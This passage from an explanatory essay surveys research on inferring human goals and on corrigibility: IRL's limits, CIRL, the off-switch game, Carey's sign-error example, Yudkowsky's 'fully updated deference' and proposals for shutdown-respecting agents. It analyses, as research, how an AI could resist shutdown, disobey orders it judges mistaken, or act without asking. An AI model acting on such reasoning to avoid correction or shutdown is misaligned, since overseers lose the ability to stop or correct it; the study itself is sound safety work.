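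These are worst-case results, so they don't show that IRL usually fails. A sensible prior would give very little weight to a secret reward of 900 for entering the kitchen, and Skalse and Abate noted that limiting the set of possible reward functions might avoid some of the problems, provided the true one stays in the set. But the results do undermine the idea that a roughly accurate model of people is automatically good enough. Skalse and Abate recommended checking inferred reward functions carefully and combining IRL with other sources of data.

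### Learning how people go wrong

If researchers cannot list every human bias, a machine might learn the biases from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested this idea at the Center in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). They trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans, then searched for the reward function that best reproduced the person's behavior when fed through that network.

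To get around the Armstrong-Mindermann theorem, the researchers assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, then added one of two further assumptions. In one version, they already knew what the person wanted in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks. In the other, they assumed that the person was close to rational, so they started the network off as a rational planner and let it adjust.

The simulated people moved around a 14 × 14 grid. Some were shortsighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Half of them also acted with random noise. The table shows the average share of the maximum reward that a machine earned by pursuing the inferred goals.

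| Assumption about the person | Reward earned |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 67% |
| Noisily rational | 80% |
| Planner learned, some goals known | 90% |
| Planner learned, starting from a rational one | 85–86% |
| Planner learned with neither aid | −4% to 3% |

The last row is what the theorem would lead one to expect. Without a normative assumption, the inferred goals were worthless.

All the methods in the table used a neural network that could only approximate planning, which lowered their performance. When the person was perfectly rational, an exact planning algorithm earned 98%, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. Shah and colleagues concluded that the approximation hurt performance more than learning the biases helped. Their detailed results are more favorable to learning than this conclusion suggests. The exact algorithm did better on people with a bias but no noise.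 On two of the noisy groups, however, it earned only 9%, while the learned planners earned about 80% or more.

Shah later told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that he now mostly agreed with the case for the noisily rational model. He said a model needs to give every action a decent probability and better actions a higher one. That is close to the condition Skalse and Abate found harmless. Such a model fails when people make the same mistake every time, because the robot then infers that they wanted the result.

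A person's mistakes can even help a robot learn what she wants, if the robot knows their pattern. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards and a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her path doesn't reveal her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the robot which one she prefers.

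Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, found something similar for people who are still discovering what they like in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026). Suppose a viewer tries different kinds of film and gradually settles on the best. A recommendation system that knows only this about her can learn her favorite but not how she feels about the rest. Someone who only watches thrillers may dislike comedies or enjoy them just as much.

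A noisily rational viewer's choices reveal more. If β = 1 and she ends up choosing thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, then thrillers are worth ln(60/30) ≈ 0.69 more to her than comedies, and comedies ln(30/10) ≈ 1.10 more than documentaries. The researchers proved that estimating values this way becomes accurate as she learns, but takes longer when she rarely chooses some options. They also acknowledged that noisy rationality is not a realistic model of people's limited ability to reason.

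Other recent approaches can infer rewards from behavior, but they require researchers to know something about the rewards in advance. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) starts from the negative results above and proposes training a model on tasks with known rewards, so that it learns to infer rewards directly from behavior. Economists have a related method for inferring preferences from sequences of choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a result that researchers can recover the reward function exactly if they know of some policy whose average reward is zero in every state.

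### Asking, teaching and cognitive science

Another reply is that CIRL, the Center's own model, lets a robot ask questions and lets the human teach it. In a 2021 interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell argued that advanced systems would have to rely on people communicating their goals deliberately. He said plain IRL cannot use a person's description of what she wants, because it would treat the description only as an example of how to talk.

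With limited data, this makes a large difference, as the cooking game showed. But it doesn't solve Christiano's problem, because his table already includes the person's answer to every possible question. An answer is one more piece of behavior, and people can be wrong about what they want or say what they think they should. A robot that takes answers as sincere relies on a normative assumption, which is good for most everyday questions but weaker for questions about how to run a city. Hadfield-Menell also noted that people's biology and upbringing limit how much they can convey about their goals.

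After a discussion with Russell, Christiano reported Russell's reply that the problem may be hard in the limit, but that cognitive science might keep pace with AI. If it did, people would understand human error well enough at each stage to be happy with machines that acted on the best current guess about human values. Christiano found this mostly plausible if such methods only had to work for a short time, or if AI did much of the cognitive science. In 2015, however, he had thought progress in cognitive science was more likely to show that the question "what does this person want?" was not well defined.

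The Minecraft assistant slightly supports Russell's view, because its model of human builders was good enough to be useful. But the task was narrow and had a definite goal, and Christiano had expected IRL to work in such cases.

### Whether CIRL solves the problem or states it

Hadfield-Menell told Filan that assistance games such as CIRL are "first and foremost" an analytical tool. Researchers can use them to study how well a given human strategy and robot strategy would work together, and what kinds of mistakes the pair could withstand. He said that designing a present-day system as the solution to an assistance game would not meaningfully reduce existential risk on its own, because current methods could not track uncertainty well enough in a system powerful enough to be dangerous. He thought the games were more useful for identifying which research to pursue, especially on how machines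 estimate their uncertainty about what people want.

Christiano suggested that critics of CIRL might do better to call it a restatement of the alignment problem, and so compare it with other ways of stating the problem instead of with proposed solutions. He was not sure that the critics he had in mind saw it that way.

This is close to Hadfield-Menell's own description. CIRL defines what it would mean for a robot to serve someone whose goals it doesn't know, but it does not specify a model of that person. Even as a restatement of the problem, it was more productive than the informal version because it let researchers prove results such as the one about expert demonstrations.

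## Whether uncertainty makes a machine accept correction

Russell had concluded that a machine unsure of its objective has a reason to leave its off switch alone. In November 2016, three months after the Center opened, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) formalized that conclusion as a theorem in *The Off-Switch Game*. The paper starts from the opposite worry, that almost any goal gives a machine an incentive to stay on, even if nobody programmed it to value survival, because it can't achieve much after someone turns it off.

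Researchers call a machine corrigible if it is disposed to let people correct it or switch it off. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains, the original definition also required a machine to repair broken safety measures and not to deceive its programmers. Most of the mathematics concerns only the off switch.

### Three moves

The off-switch game is a small CIRL game. The robot has one possible action, worth U to the human. She knows U, while the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

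As an illustration, suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Its options are worth:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting for a rational human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is the best choice because the human blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. Theorem 1 shows more generally that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if the robot is 99% sure that the action is good.

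The result depends on the link between the human's choice and the value of the action. If she pressed the switch at random, her choice would carry no information about that value. Waiting for her would only mean that the action was sometimes blocked, and the robot would do at least as well by picking the better of acting and switching itself off.

### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e. Waiting is worth

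0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e,

which falls to 2, the value of acting at once, at e = 0.4. That is also the robot's own chance of being wrong about the action. With equal stakes on both sides, the robot waits only if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 90% sure stops waiting once she errs more than 10% of the time, and a robot that is certain waits only for someone who never errs.

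Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyzed the case of a noisily rational human, assuming that the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve. The robot's incentive to wait is then a gain minus a loss. The gain is the variance of the robot's belief multiplied by the average rate at which the human's chance of allowing the action rises with its value. The loss is the size of the robot's average estimate multiplied by the probability that the human overrules that estimate. More uncertainty in the robot therefore favors waiting, while more randomness in the human's choices weighs against it.

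"The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges limits to this approach. An autonomous car driving a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler doesn't. In a simulation, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait for the human but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. The human's decision was also the robot's only source of information. A robot that could learn about U another way might prefer to do that first and then decide for itself.

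The off-switch game took the robot's uncertainty as given. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that learns what a person wants from a series of her orders and can decline to follow them. They proved that the best such robot obeys every order only if she is perfectly rational. Otherwise, the robot defers to her less as it becomes more certain of what she wants. It learns to recognize her mistakes, and in the long run it obeys only the orders that serve her best.

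This is good for the human if the robot's model of her is right. In simulations, a robot whose model left out some of the things she cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot whose model included irrelevant things obeyed more than it needed to, but still did well. Milli and colleagues recommended erring toward obedience. They also proposed that the robot obey the first ten orders, check whether its model can explain them, and keep obeying if it can't.

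### A sign error

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asked what happens if the robot's programmers make a mistake. In Carey's game, the robot chooses between a risky action and a safe one. The risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot calculate 2 + 52θ instead.

| | True value of risky action | Value to a faulty robot | Value of safe action |
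|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| θ = 1 | −50 | 54 | 1 |

A faulty robot always takes the risky action, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. In half of these cases θ is 1, so 5% of all games end in a loss of 50. Even if the human gives the best possible orders, the expected value is

0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

Allowing her to order a shutdown partway through doesn't help. The faulty robot calculates that continuing is worth at least 2 and shutting down is worth 0, so it treats her order as a mistake. It is uncertain about the size of θ but not about its sign.

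The result changes if the programmers program the robot to shut down on command, whatever it calculates. The human can then order the safe action and shut the robot down if it does anything else. She gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an expected value of 0.9.

The earlier theorems don't cover this case because they assume that the robot reasons correctly from a correct prior and reward function. Carey chose the 10% and the 50, so the example doesn't show how likely such a failure is. A bad enough bug can defeat any design, but people need an off switch most when something else has already gone wrong, so a switch that works only if the rest of the program is right offers little protection.

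The test that Milli and colleagues propose has a similar weakness. A robot that records a good action and a bad one as the same action will predict the human's orders perfectly and pass the test, but it may then do the bad one every time.

Carey wanted a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that would work even if the rest of the program contained serious errors. But it was difficult to also give the robot a reason to keep the module. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot shut down instead of doing its job. Matching the shutdown reward to what the robot expected from continuing worked when avoiding the switch would slightly reduce the robot's total reward, but failed when avoiding it would slightly increase that total.

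### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, raised an objection that applies even if the machine has no bugs. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* illustrates it with a machine that is unsure which of three goals is right. The machine starts pursuing one, sees its programmers move toward the off switch, and concludes that the right goal must be one of the other two.

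Suppose that achieving the right goal perfectly is worth 100, a compromise between the two remaining goals is worth 50, and what people would achieve without the machine is worth 70. If the machine can only pursue the compromise or be switched off, it should let people switch it off. But if it can also stay on, learn from people which goal is right, and then pursue that goal, and it expects to reach 95 that way, it prefers to stay on.

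The general argument has five steps:

1. An uncertain machine defers to people because their behavior contains information about its goal that it lacks.
2. If their behavior contains that information, the machine can learn it by observing them.
3. Once it has learned all it can, any remaining uncertainty makes no difference, and it acts on its average estimate as if that were a fixed goal.
4. A capable machine can foresee this. If it expects to pursue the final goal better than people would, it already has a reason to avoid being switched off.
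5. Whether it accepts correction therefore depends on the goal it will end up with. If that goal is wrong, the machine resists correction just as a machine with a fixed wrong goal would.

One possible fix is to make the machine believe it can't learn its goal from people. But then it has no reason to think they would pursue the goal well, and so no reason to defer to them.

The second step of the argument goes beyond the off-switch game. That game ends after one decision, so a robot told to stop has no later chance to use what it has learned. In a longer game, an order to stop is evidence against the current plan, but some other plan may still be worth more than shutting down.

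### The exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explained the objection and printed replies from both men. Its example was a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favorite color. Because the machine is uncertain about the color, it asks people, but it no longer needs them once it has learned the answer.

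Russell answered that this machine is completely certain of something terrible, that people want paperclips in one of three colors. That could happen only if its designers gave it a prior that assigned zero probability to every other possibility. A sensible prior is broad and doesn't exclude the truth. Even a prior that narrowly missed the truth might be good enough, because if the closest goal it allowed gave people 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably still do far better than on their own.

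Russell also defended the off-switch result. He argued that the machine does best to announce any action and wait for the human's decision, unless it already knows what that decision will be. The same applies to "stay on and keep observing". He saw no problem with that action if it is guaranteed to be harmless, but if it might do harm, for example by using scarce resources, the machine again has a reason to ask.

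Yudkowsky replied that a machine can stop asking before it is certain. It stops when it expects to lose more by gathering further evidence than it would gain, and it can predict when that will happen. He expected that any learning rule people currently know how to write down would leave the machine's average estimate so far from human values that maximizing it would destroy everything people care about. He agreed that a rule for learning human values is probably much simpler than a full description of them. But if the rule were flawed, which is the only case in which the machine would need correcting, the machine wouldn't let anyone fix the flaw.

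According to the essay, Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that no further evidence would correct. Russell's argument holds unless this could happen, in which case Yudkowsky's does.

This makes the outcome depend mostly on the machine's prior. Suppose the truth is one of the possibilities the machine considers, and its beliefs are well calibrated, so that things it thinks 90% likely happen 90% of the time. When such a machine expects to serve people better by staying on, it is usually right, and its reluctance to shut down does them little harm. On this view, the paperclip machine fails because its prior is wrong, and fully updated deference is a form of misspecification, like Carey's sign error.

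That is a fair diagnosis, but it doesn't show that an uncertain machine would let people switch it off. Including the truth in the prior is not enough, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behavior alone can't single it out. Skalse and Abate's results on small modeling errors also cast doubt on Russell's 99.9%. Russell is right that uncertainty gives a well-designed machine a reason to accept correction, but, as Yudkowsky argues, it doesn't protect against a mistake in how the machine learns.

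### When the machine knows more

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant about the action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption. Russell was one of the researchers. In their main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code it has written is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

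| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, she learns nothing about the code from being asked. With version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. With version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. The expected value of always asking is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She then knows that if it asks, the code is modern, so she agrees only if she has version 2.0. The expected value rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, which is the best possible. So even an assistant that shares the goals of a perfectly rational human sometimes does best by not giving her the chance to stop it.

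Garber and colleagues proved that the assistant can always defer without loss if it knows nothing useful that the human doesn't. When it does know something useful that the human doesn't, giving the human more information or the assistant less can make the best assistant defer less often. Letting them exchange short messages can have the same effect, but an assistant that can report everything it sees can always defer without loss.

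These proofs assume a single round, a rational human, shared payoffs and no penalty for asking. In the earlier example of an action worth +10 or −10, waiting gained the robot 4, so it would act at once if asking lowered its payoff by more than that. In the file example, acting without permission also makes the human better off, at least by the payoffs in the table. The researchers were concerned that such payoffs may not include everything she wants, in which case she loses her chance to object.

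### Ranking deference above the task

*The Veto Variable* (2026) still limits the off-switch result to cases where the machine's uncertainty is calibrated and the human is rational enough. It also points to a proposal by Thornley that doesn't need uncertainty. Thornley's machine has no preference between running for a shorter or a longer time, so it has little reason to avoid or seek shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the assistance game but adds a shutdown instruction to what the human communicates. This approach requires the human's preferences about shutdown to be independent of her other preferences.

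Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, first posted in July 2025, makes deference a goal in its own right. The machine has five goals, in order of priority: waiting for permission, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Their weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for acting without permission.

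For example, suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10, and the five weights are 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1. The machine scores +1 for deference if it waits and −1 if it acts without permission, so acting lowers its total by 2 × 43 = 86. In return, the machine could gain at most 44 from truthfulness, 21 from avoiding irreversible effects and 20 from the task, for a total of 85.

Nayebi proved that in a single round, a machine following any optimal policy waits for permission, leaves the switch alone and tells the truth. This holds no matter how information is divided between human and machine, and even if the human makes mistakes. If engineers can only approximate the five goals, the probability of a violation is at most proportional to the size of their errors.

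A further theorem covers many rounds and any copies the machine makes of itself, but its conditions are very restrictive. A safety margin must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a certain sum, where γ is the discount factor. The margin is always smaller than the fourth weight and the sum is more than four times that weight, so γ must be below 1/9. The machine must therefore value the next round less than a ninth as much as the current one. The bound on the probability of a violation also grows more than ninefold with each added round. Over ten rounds it multiplies the engineers' errors by more than 400 million, so it guarantees almost nothing unless those errors are extremely small.

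Nayebi proved that an obedient machine isn't necessarily beneficial, and that a beneficial one isn't necessarily obedient. The proof that people benefit assumes that the human always stops an action when she should expect it to be worse than shutdown, and that switching the machine off does no harm on average. Nayebi also noted that the framework isn't ready for current language models, since someone still has to find a way to train the five goals into them.

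The proposal comes close to what Carey asked for, because engineers could check a short list of safety goals more easily than a prior over everything people might want. A sign error in the deference goal would still be disastrous. The machine would also wait for permission from whoever is in charge, even if that were the toddler in the car.
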